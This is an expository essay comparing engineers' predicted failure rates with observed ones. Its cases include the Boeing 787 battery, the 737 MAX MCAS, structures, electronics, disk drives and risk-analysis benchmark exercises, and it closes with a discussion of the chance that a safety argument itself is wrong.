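Boeing based its predicted failure rate for the 787's battery on cells in industrial use, and the prediction proved about 400 times too low. NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) describes the method as consistent with industry practice for parts that are made by a controlled process and face similar stresses in use. But industrial cells don't face all the same stresses as an aircraft battery, which goes through changes of altitude.

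Boeing also had to predict how bad a failure would be, and for this it relied on the nail test that the battery's maker, GS Yuasa, ran in November 2006. The neighbouring cells got hotter but none vented, so Boeing's safety assessment left out the possibility that overheating could spread from cell to cell.

The NTSB found several differences between this test and an aircraft in service:

- GS Yuasa ran it at the normal temperature of the electronics bay, which Boeing put at 10 to 15°C. Boeing's specification allowed the battery to operate at up to 70°C.
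- The battery was not earthed, as it would be on the aircraft.
- The design was not final, and GS Yuasa later changed the arrangement of the vents.
- The investigators found records of only this one battery-level nail test, so nobody could tell how much the result might vary.

After the incidents, the NTSB and the testing company UL repeated the nail test at 70°C, and the overheating spread to all eight cells even without earthing. In the Japan Transport Safety Board's tests, the overheating spread in both earthed batteries but not in a third, which was unearthed and at 30°C. GS Yuasa's result was probably correct for the conditions it chose, but Boeing was wrong to apply it to other conditions.

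Boeing took the 70°C limit from the nickel-cadmium batteries on its other aircraft, but the new lithium-ion cells began to heat themselves at 62°C. GS Yuasa had tried to find the temperature at which a cell vented, but the NTSB thought the company might not have kept the cells hot for long enough.

During a test of the electrical system in July 2009, a battery accidentally charged too fast and a cell vented, again without affecting its neighbours. The NTSB rejected this as further evidence that overheating would not spread between cells, because the test did not examine the factors that make it spread. None of the tests that GS Yuasa ran to qualify the battery drove a cell into uncontrolled overheating.

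Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, told the House Transportation Committee that a colleague had proposed a steel enclosure for the battery during certification, in case the assumption was wrong. FAA managers left the decision to Boeing employees authorised to act for the agency, who decided against it. After the two ventings, the FAA required a steel enclosure. An enclosure would have limited the damage whether the true rate of venting was one in 10 million hours or one in 26,000.

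### The 737 MAX

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, which tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that adjusts the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and one faulty sensor could activate the software.

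The FAA's guidance classes failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and more severe failures have to be rarer. The usual limits are 1 in 100,000 flight hours for a major failure, 1 in 10 million for a hazardous one and 1 in a billion for a catastrophic one. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, meaning it might reduce the pilots' control or add to their workload. Indonesian investigators found that, because of this classification, Boeing did not carry out a more rigorous analysis that could have exposed the design's problems (Insurance Journal, 2019).

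Boeing chose the class by assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it straight away. It made the same assumptions for all its models, in line with FAA guidance. Malaysiakini reports from the Indonesian investigation that Boeing assumed a response within three seconds, while a House Transportation Committee statement (2020) gives the assumption in federal guidelines as four. Boeing did not tell the FAA that a test pilot in one of its own simulator sessions had taken more than 10 seconds and called the result "catastrophic".

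Boeing's formal simulator tests were also easier than a real failure. The engineers moved the tail as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that would cause the movement. A bad sensor also makes the control column shake and triggers warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree, so real pilots would have to work out what was wrong while several alarms were going off.

That happened on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes. A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and landed safely after switching off the tail's electric motor. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing all 157 people on board. Its crew seem to have switched off the motor too, but the aircraft was already badly out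 of balance, and the recorded data suggest that they later turned the motor back on.

ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* cites industry officials' rough estimate of two catastrophic accidents per million flights. If a flight lasts two hours on average, that is one per million flight hours, which is 1,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure but a tenth of the limit for a major one. Counting the Lion Air flight that landed safely raises the rate of known malfunctions by half, which is still well within the limit for a major failure. On these figures, MCAS may have malfunctioned no more often than that limit allowed, and Boeing's mistake was in predicting how pilots would respond. The factor of 1,000 isn't a true gap ratio, because it compares the accident rate with a limit and not with Boeing's own estimate.

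MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor reported too high an angle, as its designers intended, so software that met its specification and had no coding errors could still have caused both crashes.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told airlines how pilots should respond and estimated what would happen if Boeing did not change the software. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* puts the estimate at 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives the fleet size as 4,800 aircraft. Under the FAA's rules, a result above 0.02 requires at least a formal directive to airlines. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the agency believed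 99 out of 100 crews could follow the new instructions and react within 10 seconds.

The analysis probably understated the danger, although an FAA representative later told the Washington Examiner (*'Clear from the beginning'*) that such analyses often overstate it. The second crash came 132 days after the first, when airlines had fewer than 400 of the aircraft. Published accounts put the life of the fleet at 30 to 45 years. If 15.4 crashes were spread evenly over the life of a 4,800-aircraft fleet, the chance of one happening in those 132 days would be only 1% to 1.5%. The instructions to pilots should have made it even less likely. One crash could be bad luck, but an estimate that was too low explains it more easily.

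The House committee compared MCAS with the 787's battery and said that Boeing and the FAA had treated neither as safety critical. This is a little unfair in the battery's case, because Boeing did class a battery fire as catastrophic.

### What the record of software in service shows

Claimed failure rates for software are hard to compare with observed ones, partly because developers of critical software often don't have to state a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from how a program was built, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

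Researchers have published many models that predict when a program will next fail. But in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones said he had found no paper comparing such predictions with actual failures. Littlewood (2025) replied that he had published ways of making this comparison about forty years earlier.

In one of these, the u-plot, the model predicts before each failure how likely the program is to have failed by any given time. When the program fails, the analyst records the predicted probability for that moment as u. If the predictions are good, the values of u are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 20% of them are below 0.2. If 60% are below 0.2, the program is failing sooner than predicted and the model is too optimistic. The analyst can then correct later predictions by reading the model's 20% as 60%. Littlewood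 found that this kind of recalibration could improve a model's predictions.

The method requires data from a run of failures, so it suits programs that are still fairly unreliable and can't help with a system that has never failed. Littlewood also agreed with Jones that little data has been published. Jones's blog post *Deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (The Shape of Code, 2025) concludes that models better than a worst-case estimate do not yet exist.

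Software has done well in some demanding uses. Feynman thought highly of how the Shuttle's flight software was checked. In the same mailing-list discussion, Ladkin (2025) pointed to the "manifest success" of critical avionics but gave no figures. He also described a company whose software-based sensors for chemical plants and similar sites had shown no software error in well over a decade. The company's evidence is not public, so outsiders can't tell how many sensors it covers or what failure rate, if any, the company had claimed.

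Such records could support much lower failure rates than testing can. If a company had 1,000 sensors running continuously for ten years without a software failure, it would have about 88 million hours of experience, and the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1 in 29 million hours. This estimate holds only if all the sensors ran the same version of the software, if someone would have noticed and reported every failure, and if future users will give the software the same mix of inputs. Even then, most systems would not accumulate enough hours to support a rate of one failure in a billion hours. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century without a failure.

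## Which kinds of prediction have held up?

Many engineers have predicted failure rates far more accurately than Boeing did for the 787's battery, and some of their predictions were too pessimistic. Calculated collapse rates for bridges and dams are close to the observed rates. Handbook predictions of failure rates for electronics have sometimes been too high and sometimes too low, and customers replace disk drives a few times as often as the manufacturers' figures imply.

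### Bridges, dams and other structures

*Development of Safety in Structural Standards* (Proske, 2023) compares the median calculated failure probability with the median observed collapse rate for eight kinds of structure. It divides the calculated value by the observed one, which is the inverse of the gap ratio, so a result above 1 means the calculations were too pessimistic.

| Structure | Calculated, per million a year | Observed, per million a year | Proske's ratio | Gap ratio |
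|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 200 | 117 | 1.71 | 0.59 |
| Dams | 346 | 302 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| Tunnels | 530 | 215 | 2.47 | 0.41 |
| Retaining walls | 1,350 | 814 | 1.66 | 0.60 |
| Buildings | 10.6 | 3.3 | 3.21 | 0.31 |
| Stadiums | 280 | 33 | 2.50 | 0.12 |
| Wind turbines | 123 | 94 | 1.31 | 0.76 |
| Nuclear plants | 20.4 | 23.1 | 0.88 | 1.13 |

The stadium row must contain a misprint, because 280 divided by 33 is 8.5, not 2.50. Every other calculation is within about a factor of three of the observed rate, and only the one for nuclear plants is too optimistic. Proske puts the typical ratio at about 2 and attributes the difference to quality checks and cautious assumptions that the calculations leave out.

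The observed rates for common structures rest on a lot of evidence. On Proske's figures, the world's 5.25 million bridges would suffer about 600 collapses a year. But the calculations may be right partly by luck. Structural standards mostly rely on models of one type of failure at a time, such as a beam giving way under load, whereas floods cause most bridge collapses. Floods in Germany in July 2021 destroyed at least 62 bridges. A calculation that overstates the risk of overloading and ignores floods could still give roughly the right total. For buildings, Proske left out collapses in individual earthquakes, the main cause of collapse, which makes the calculations look more pessimistic than they were. Proske also compares whole groups of structures, and the calculations may have been made after the structures were already in use.

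The observed nuclear rate of 23 per million reactor-years needs the most caution. At that rate, the world's reactors would have had only a third of an accident in the 15,000 reactor-years to 2012. Three Mile Island alone would give a rate of 67 per million, so Proske's figure cannot be a simple count of core damage accidents. It is a median, which can be low even if a few records are very bad. *Comparison of Large Dam Failure Frequencies with Failure Probabilities* (Proske 2018) pooled published statistics for different regions and periods to get its observed rate for dams. If reactor rates in five regions were 0, 0, 20, 500 and 1,000 per million, the median would be 20 and the average 304. The number of accidents depends on the average. The most defensible worldwide count is five accidents, or about 330 per million, which gives Proske's calculated value a gap ratio of 16. The table is therefore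 poor evidence that reactor PRAs are accurate.

### Electronic equipment

Handbooks of part failure rates have had critics for almost as long as they have existed. According to *Electronic Reliability Prediction* (Jones, 2008), the US military first published its handbook, MIL-HDBK-217, in 1962, and the first direct attack on the method came in 1968 under the title "Reliability Prediction—Help or Hoax?".

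In the same year, the aerospace company TRW tested a similar handbook for the US Air Force. In *Reliability Prediction and Demonstration for Ground Electronic Equipment*, Bellinger, Pittler and Shelton (1968) prepared new predictions for radars, receivers, computers and other equipment already in use, then compared them with the average time between failures in the field. A device that runs twice as long between failures as predicted has a gap ratio of 0.5.

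All nine of the digital devices without vacuum tubes failed less often than predicted, with a median gap ratio of 0.26. The 11 analog devices without tubes had a median of 0.67, with a range of 0.04 to 2. Equipment with tubes tended to fail more often than predicted. The predictions were good for ranking digital devices against one another (a correlation of 0.96 with the field results) but nearly useless for ranking analog devices (0.27).

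The pessimistic predictions are surprising, because the handbook left out design faults and poor maintenance, both of which Bellinger and colleagues found in the field reports they examined. Its failure rates for parts must have been far too high, which more than offset these omissions. The sample also favoured low failure rates, since it consisted of mature equipment that was past its early troubles.

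Peter and colleagues collected later comparisons of predicted and observed failure rates for 14 products, including aircraft controls, circuit boards and office computers. Twelve of the 14 failed less often than predicted, and observed failure rates ranged from 0.08 to 1.9 times the predicted rates. The review states that computers lasted three orders of magnitude longer than predicted, but its table gives factors of 7.5 and 11.8. The handbook's predictions could be far too pessimistic for new parts. When analysts extended its model for 4K memory chips to 64K chips, they calculated an average of 13 seconds between failures.

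Predictions for military systems have usually erred the other way. Peter and colleagues cite a 2013 survey of American defence systems in which the predicted time between failures was always longer than the demonstrated time, by factors from 1.2 to 218. They also give results from a 1987 test of radios from nine competing vendors:

| Vendor | Predicted hours between failures | Observed hours | Gap ratio |
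|---|---|---|---|
| A | 811 | 98 | 8.3 |
| B | 1,269 | 74 | 17 |
| C | 1,845 | 2,174 | 0.85 |
| D | 2,000 | 624 | 3.2 |
| E | 2,000 | 51 | 39 |
| F | 2,304 | 6,903 | 0.33 |
| G | 2,450 | 472 | 5.2 |
| H | 2,840 | 1,160 | 2.4 |
| I | 3,080 | 3,612 | 0.85 |

The vendors' predictions differ by up to a factor of 4, but the observed failure rates differ by up to a factor of 135. Vendors D and E made the same prediction, yet E's radio failed 12 times as often as D's, a difference that a buyer comparing only the predictions would have missed.

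Two differences between the samples probably explain some of the conflict. First, Bellinger and colleagues made their own predictions for mature equipment, whereas the 2013 survey used predictions from contractors, who have a commercial reason to predict a long time between failures. Second, the 2013 survey and the radio comparison both include results from tests instead of service.

Eames (1978) argued that a careful analyst should usually predict a failure rate within a factor of two of the rate seen in use. Of the 43 devices above with individual results (20 from Bellinger and colleagues, 14 products and nine radios), only 13 had predictions that close, and 26 had predictions within a factor of four. Thirty of the 43 predictions were too pessimistic. Handbook predictions are imprecise, but they don't support a general rule that engineers are too optimistic.

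### Disk drives

Disk drives are a good test of predicted failure rates because there are so many of them. Makers print an average time to failure on the data sheet. In the 2000s this was typically 1 million to 1.5 million hours, which implies that 0.58% to 0.88% of drives fail each year. *Disk failures in the real world* (Schroeder and Gibson, 2007) analysed replacement records for about 100,000 drives at supercomputing sites and internet companies. Customers replaced an average of 3% of drives a year, 3.4 times the higher data-sheet rate. The annual replacement rate for different groups of drives ranged from 0.5% to 13.5%.

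Part of this gap comes from the definition of failure. Customers replace any drive that fails their own checks, and one maker reported finding nothing wrong with 43% of returned drives. If only the other 57% had really failed, the average failure rate would be about 1.7% a year, still twice the data-sheet rate.

The makers' figures were most accurate for new drives. In the system with the longest record, replacements in the first year were no higher than the data sheet implied, but in the fourth and fifth years they were 7 to 10 times higher. These drives wore out sooner than their makers assumed, whereas rockets and AI-enabled medical devices have had the most trouble when new.

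Predictions that depend on several disks failing together are probably less accurate than the factor of 3.4 suggests. Storage systems with spare copies can lose data if a second disk fails before the first is rebuilt, and designers often calculate that risk by assuming that disks fail independently and at a constant rate. On that assumption, the system should have had 20 or more replacements in fewer than 1 in 400 months, but it had that many in nearly 1 in 5, partly because the drives were ageing.

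More recent drives seem to do better. The cloud storage company Backblaze (2026) reports a failure rate of 1.36% for 2025 across 344,196 drives. Tom's Hardware's *Cloud storage company releases its 2025 hard drive reliability report* gives the count as 4,317 failures in about 116 million days of operation. With so many failures, the 95% interval is only 1.32% to 1.40%. The rate is 1.5 to 2.3 times the 2007 data-sheet rates, but this is not a gap ratio because manufacturers may state different rates for today's drives.

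### Spacecraft that outlasted their plans

Some spacecraft have lasted so much longer than planned that their designers seem to have been far too pessimistic. NASA planned for its Mars rover Opportunity, which landed in January 2004, to work for 90 Martian days. It worked until June 2018, more than 50 times as long.

But a spacecraft's design life is usually the minimum the mission needs, not an estimate of how long the craft will last. Suppose engineers want a 99% chance of surviving 90 days and the failure rate λ is constant. Then e^(−90λ) = 0.99, so λ is about 0.00011 a day and the average life is about 9,000 days, or 25 years. A rover that only just met this standard would have a better than even chance of lasting 14 years. If the standard were 90%, the average life would be about 850 days and the chance of lasting 14 years about 1 in 400. So a spacecraft's long life shows that its designers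 were too pessimistic only if they also stated its chance of reaching its design life.

### Long histories and moderate claims

Engineers may predict failures of parts better than failures of whole systems. Siu and colleagues report good agreement between predictions and observations for nuclear plant components, while analysts still argue about the totals for whole plants. Pacemaker batteries also fit this pattern, but the 787's battery cell, which is a part, and bridges, which are whole systems, do not.

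A long record of similar items explains these cases better. Engineers have thousands of years of experience with bridges and decades with pacemaker batteries, but GS Yuasa had no service history for its new cell. A long record with the general type is not enough if the design is new. Starting in 1830, French builders put up more than 200 cable bridges within a few years. They stopped after the Basse-Chaîne bridge collapsed in 1850, killing over 200 people. The problem is milder for disk drives. Makers estimate a new model's failure rate from accelerated tests or earlier models, and they are usually off by a factor of a few, not hundreds.

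Moderate claims have also done better than extreme ones. Weatherwax's estimate of 1 in 35 for the Shuttle and the CubeSat builders' 16.5% were each within a factor of about two of the observed rate, even though both systems had little history. NASA managers' 1 in 100,000 and General Electric's one in a million for reactors were each at least 500 times too low. This is partly arithmetic, because a failure rate cannot exceed 100%, so a claim of 1 in 35 can be at most 35 times too low.

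However, a small predicted rate is not always an extreme claim. The calculated rate for buildings, about 1 in 94,000 a year, proved too pessimistic. Boeing's rate of 1 in 10 million per flight hour is equivalent to about 1 in 3,300 a year for an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, which is higher than the rate for buildings.

A better test of whether a claimed failure rate is extreme is to multiply it by the amount of relevant experience. The world has about 2 billion buildings, so the calculated rate implies some 21,000 collapses a year, and engineers would soon notice a large error. Boeing's rate implied 0.005 battery ventings in the fleet's first 52,000 hours, and before the first flight the battery had no service record. In the cases with the largest gap ratios, as in Boeing's, the claimed rate was too low to check against the available record. Such a claim may be right, but an error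 in it can go unnoticed until something fails.

### Why accurate predictions are hard to find

These cases are not a random sample, because people look up what the designers had predicted after an accident but seldom do so when the record is good.

This can produce large gap ratios even if every prediction is correct. Suppose 1,000 new aircraft parts each have a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10 million hours, and the claim is exactly right. After 52,000 hours of use for each part, about five will have failed once. The observed rate for each of those five is 1 in 52,000 hours, which gives a gap ratio of about 190. The ratio for the rest is zero. The average over all 1,000 is about 1, but a reader who learns only about the failures will conclude that engineers are too optimistic by a factor of 190.

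Selection bias does not explain the 787 battery's record. If Boeing's predicted rate had been right, the chance of two ventings would have been only 1 in 74,000. Even among 1,000 such parts, the chance of finding one with so bad a record would have been only about 1.4%. Selection bias is a much more serious problem for a system that has failed only once.

Secrecy can bias the record in either direction. Schroeder and Gibson found that owners of large computer systems were reluctant to release failure data, and those that did chose which systems to include. A company with a bad record has a reason to keep it private, but good records stay private too. Ladkin supposes that legitimate assessors could see the sensor company's record of error-free software, but only under a confidentiality agreement.

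Researchers can also have a stake in the outcome. Peter and colleagues want engineers to abandon handbooks and model the physical causes of failure instead. They work at the University of Maryland centre that Jones describes as the chief advocate of that approach. They had more reason to look for the handbooks' failures than for their successes, though this doesn't make their figures wrong.

Even with a fair sample, the average depends on how the analyst calculates it. For the 11 analog devices, Bellinger and colleagues divided observed by predicted time between failures and got an average of 5.6, which makes the predictions look far too pessimistic. Inverting each result to get a gap ratio, then averaging, gives 0.82, which makes them look nearly right. Both averages give too much weight to a few large values. The geometric mean (multiply the 11 gap ratios together and take the 11th root)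 avoids this and gives 0.44. It also suits these data better, because Bellinger and colleagues found that the logarithms of the ratios roughly follow a bell curve.

The geometric mean does not work when some systems have never failed, because a single zero makes the mean zero. An analyst could instead multiply each system's claimed failure rate by its time in use to get its expected failures, add these up, and compare the total with the number that occurred. For the 1,000 imaginary parts, this gives about five failures expected and five observed. New and established designs would need separate totals, or the many failures of common products would outweigh the few failures of new ones.

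A fair sample would have to include every prediction recorded in a regulator's or buyer's files before a certain date, whatever the outcome. The 1987 radio test comes closest because it compares competing vendors' predictions with their results, including the predictions that held up. Six of the nine vendors were too optimistic, and the median gap ratio was 3.2. But it covers only one type of product, in a test rather than in service, and every vendor wanted the contract.

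## Why do the estimates go wrong?

Predicted failure rates are wrong for several reasons, most of which make the predictions too optimistic. One accident often has several causes, so the effects of these reasons overlap, and multiplying them together would exaggerate the total error.

### Accidents left out of the calculation

A risk model cannot include what the assessor doesn't know, as Massie and Morris point out in *Risk Acceptance Personality Paradigm*. One of their examples is the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 during a ground test in 1967. NASA had studied fires in flight at length and planned to put them out by venting the cabin to the vacuum of space. The astronaut Frank Borman later told the US Senate that he did not believe anyone in the programme had considered the ground test hazardous, although the cabin was full of pure oxygen.

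Benjamin and colleagues use reactor accidents to estimate how much such omissions matter. They count three core melts in about 15,000 reactor-years, which is four times the rate in WASH-1400. That study left out the poor instruments that kept operators at Three Mile Island from working out what was wrong. No risk analysis at the time covered the kind of harmful actions that operators took at Chernobyl. Without those two accidents, only Fukushima is left, and the rate falls to 1 in 15,000 reactor-years, close to WASH-1400's 1 in 20,000. This makes omissions the main source of the error, but only if analysts had properly understood the risk of an accident like Fukushima, which Benjamin and colleagues admit some people would dispute.

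Very rough estimates inferred from launch records put the total risk on early rocket flights at about 10 times the risk from known causes for the Soviet Soyuz family, 3 times for the American Atlas, and about equal to it for the Delta. Delta's designers had started from the Thor, an older rocket that failed in five of its first ten launches, and had replaced the parts that proved unreliable.

Applying an estimate for a mature design to its first few uses is largely the same mistake, because a new system still has faults that nobody has found. The effect can be larger than it was for rockets. Benjamin and colleagues cite data on electrical power and aircraft systems in which new equipment failed up to 12 times as often as mature equipment. In US Army systems such as helicopters and missiles, it failed up to six times as often.

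### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose a plant has two safeguards, and each fails on 1 in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, both fail on 0.001 × 0.001 of demands, or 1 in a million. But suppose 5% of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a repeated maintenance mistake. Shared causes then disable both safeguards on 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 of demands, or 1 in 20,000. Independent failures add less than 1 in a million, so the true probability is about 50 times the one calculated by assuming independence.

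The error grows as designers add safeguards. A third safeguard of the same kind lowers the estimate that assumes independence to 1 in a billion, but if the shared causes disable all three, the true probability is still 1 in 20,000, which is 50,000 times higher. With two safeguards, the probability of losing both doubles if only 0.1% of failures have a shared cause.

The 5% is only an illustration. The real fraction depends on how similar the safeguards are, and analysts have little data to estimate it from because joint failures are so rare. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, separately written programs failed together at least seven times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent.

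### Averages that hide weak parts

Analysts usually know only the average failure rate of a type of part, although some batches are much worse than others. *Can system reliability be predicted from average component reliabilities?* (Todinov, 2023) illustrates the resulting error with three invented batches of valves, which open on 96%, 86% and 31% of demands, an average of 71%. Suppose a pipeline has one valve from each batch and works only if all three open. An analyst using the average would predict that it works on 0.71³ = 36% of demands, but it would actually work on 0.96 × 0.86 × 0.31 = 26%.

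Backups can make the error larger. In another of Todinov's examples, three batches of valves fail on 69%, 14% and 4% of demands, an average of 29%. A system has three stages, each with two valves from its own batch. A stage fails only if both its valves fail, and the system fails if any stage does. Using the average for every valve gives a predicted system failure rate of 23%, but the actual rate is 49%. With three valves in each stage, the predicted rate drops to 7%, but the actual rate drops only to 33%.

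These batches vary far more than most real parts would. When failures are rare, the error in the first example almost disappears. The chance that a chain of parts fails is then roughly the sum of the parts' chances, and averaging doesn't change a sum. The error with backups shrinks but remains. Suppose three batches fail on 1, 2 and 6 in 1,000 demands, and each valve's backup comes from the same batch. Over a million demands on each pair, the three pairs would fail a total of 41 times, compared with 27 if calculated from the average rate. This is a mild common-cause problem, since a valve that fails probably came from the bad batch, and so did its backup. If the backups come from different batches, the error reverses, and using the average overstates the failure rate.

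### People, organisations and deadlines

Williams and colleagues reviewed 54 failures and other serious incidents, mostly involving launch vehicles and spacecraft. They attributed 87% of the root causes to people and less than 9% to hardware. Inadequate testing, weak systems engineering, engineering errors and mistakes in following procedures made up 63%. The random failure of a part was the sole cause in only one case.

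These percentages depend heavily on how the reviewers defined a cause. They worked out what action would have prevented each failure, then counted the absence of that action as the root cause. Almost any failure has a human cause by this definition, because somebody could always have tested more. The percentages also don't show how far a PRA would be wrong. If a PRA counted only hardware failures, and these caused 9% of accidents, its total would be about 11 times too low. In practice the error should be smaller, because the service records analysts use to estimate failure rates for parts already include some failures caused by people.

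Even so, some human mistakes are hard to find by examining one part at a time. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one organisation's software used imperial units and another's used metric. Benjamin and colleagues give this as an example of responsibility divided among organisations without enough oversight. They also cite the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another in ways nobody anticipated. Other researchers reply that organisations can counter this if they learn from mistakes and their leaders are committed to safety. Neither side gives a number that an analyst could put into a PRA.

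CREAM, a method for estimating human error, multiplies the chance of a mistake by five when people are constantly short of time. This multiplier applies only to the human part of the risk, so if human error accounted for half the risk to begin with, the total would triple. The rocket data fit this pattern, since the Soviet Union developed Soyuz in an extreme hurry and the United States developed Atlas under moderate pressure. But we can't tell from the data how much of the difference was due to haste, because the designs also differed in how new they were.

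Evidence from budgets suggests that incentives matter too. After inflation, Apollo, the Shuttle and the Hubble and Webb space telescopes cost between 3 and 4.6 times their original estimates. Benjamin and colleagues selected these examples, but they also cite a study of 34 NASA missions that found costs were generally underestimated. Random errors would have produced overestimates as well. NASA's inspector general put part of the blame on a culture of optimism, which could easily affect safety estimates too. The Shuttle's managers, who had launches to justify, estimated the risk to be a thousand times lower than the engineers did. An underestimate of failure probability can go unchallenged for decades, much longer than the few years it takes for bills to reveal an underestimate of cost.

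### When several teams assess the same plant

Between 1998 and 2001, the European Union's ASSURANCE project tested how much risk estimates depend on the analysts' choices. Seven teams of professional risk analysts from six countries assessed the same ammonia store, which had a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten pressurised tanks and equipment for unloading ships and trucks. Six teams estimated how often each of 11 accidents would happen, and the seventh only counted the barriers that would have to fail. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) report the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*.

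The teams disagreed partly because they made different assumptions about the plant. For one pipe, they assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres. The organisers therefore fixed the pipe lengths, the number of deliveries and a few other facts, and the teams calculated again. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest for eight of the accidents.

| Accident | First round | With shared assumptions |
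|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 8-inch feed pipe leaks badly | 42 | 26 |
| Pressurised tank ruptures | 26 | 33 |
| 4-inch distribution pipe breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's tank ruptures | 250 | 250 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 620 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |

Whatever the true rate is for each component, at least one team must be off by at least the square root of the ratio between the highest and lowest estimates. Even when everyone agrees on the facts, this minimum error is a factor of 2.4 for the 10-inch pipe and about 120 for the truck's unloading arm. The spread doesn't show whether the teams were too optimistic or too pessimistic on average.

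The truck's unloading arm has the largest ratio because of one team's estimate. That team considered four causes: a broken arm, a truck driving off too soon, a defective flange and a badly made connection. Published data existed only for the first, so the team guessed the other three, and its guesses dominated the total. Without its estimate, the ratio falls from 14,000 to 40. Lauridsen and colleagues call the estimate exceptionally pessimistic, but it may be the most complete, since the other teams may have agreed more closely because they left out causes for which they had no data.

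The teams also meant different things by the same words. Some assumed that a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank would release all the ammonia at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the ammonia, and one assumed that 40% of the roof would break. Such differences affected the safety zones a planner might draw around the plant. The teams' estimates of the average distance at which a resident's yearly risk of death fell to 1 in 100,000 ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres. The teams agreed much more closely on which accidents were most and least likely, so their results were more useful for deciding what to fix first than for deciding whether the plant was safe enough.

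ASSURANCE followed a series of exercises that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had organised for reactor analysts. In an early exercise on system reliability, each team's stated margin of error was significantly narrower than the spread of the teams' best estimates, according to Lauridsen and colleagues. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) lists four exercises, on system reliability, common-cause failure, human reliability and sequences of events. In the common-cause exercise, ten teams analysed the backup water supply of Germany's Grohnde reactor (*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, 1987). The human reliability exercise involved 15 teams from 11 countries (Poucet, *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*, 1988).

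Even if the teams had agreed closely, they might have shared the same mistaken data or methods. A later international study of human reliability avoided this problem by comparing predictions with what reactor crews did in a control-room simulator (Boring, Forester and colleagues, *Lessons learned on benchmarking from the international human reliability analysis empirical study*).

### The chance that the argument is wrong

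An analyst can reduce each of these errors but can never be sure that none remain. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, propose adding the remaining chance of error to the estimate. They were writing about fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, but their reasoning applies to any claimed probability.

A calculated probability of failure is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. The argument is either sound or wrong, so a failure can happen in two ways that exclude each other, and their probabilities add. The probability of each is the chance of being in that situation multiplied by the chance of failure there:

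P(failure) = P(failure | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(failure | argument wrong) × P(wrong)

The vertical bar means "given that". A safety report gives only the claimed probability, P(failure | argument sound). The argument-error probability, P(wrong), is the chance that the reasoning is wrong in a way that matters.

Ord and colleagues consider a reported 1 in a billion chance of catastrophe. They suppose that the argument behind it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and that, if it is wrong, the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a wrong argument then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million, to the chance of catastrophe, which makes the total about 1,000 times the reported figure.

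If the claimed probability of failure is c, the argument behind it is wrong with probability e, and failure has probability q when the argument is wrong, then the total probability of failure is c(1 − e) + eq. Dividing this total by c gives an expected gap of (1 − e) + eq/c. The second term grows as c shrinks and dominates once c is well below eq.

| Claimed probability | Expected gap if e = 0.001 and q = 0.001 | Expected gap if e = 0.01 and q = 0.1 |
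|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0 | 11 |
| 1 in a million | 2.0 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The expected gap of 1,000 is an average that comes almost entirely from rare, large errors. With the inputs in the middle column, 999 of every 1,000 claims of 1 in a billion are exactly right, and one is too low by a factor of a million. Someone deciding whether to accept the risk needs the average, but it describes a typical claim poorly.

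When a claimed probability is very small, its exact value hardly affects the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. A claim of 10⁻²⁰ would give the same total for any plausible e and q.

### Where the two new numbers could come from

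Ord and colleagues use error rates from science and other fields to gauge the probability that an argument is flawed. One study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. Another study found errors in roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, and audits have found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets.

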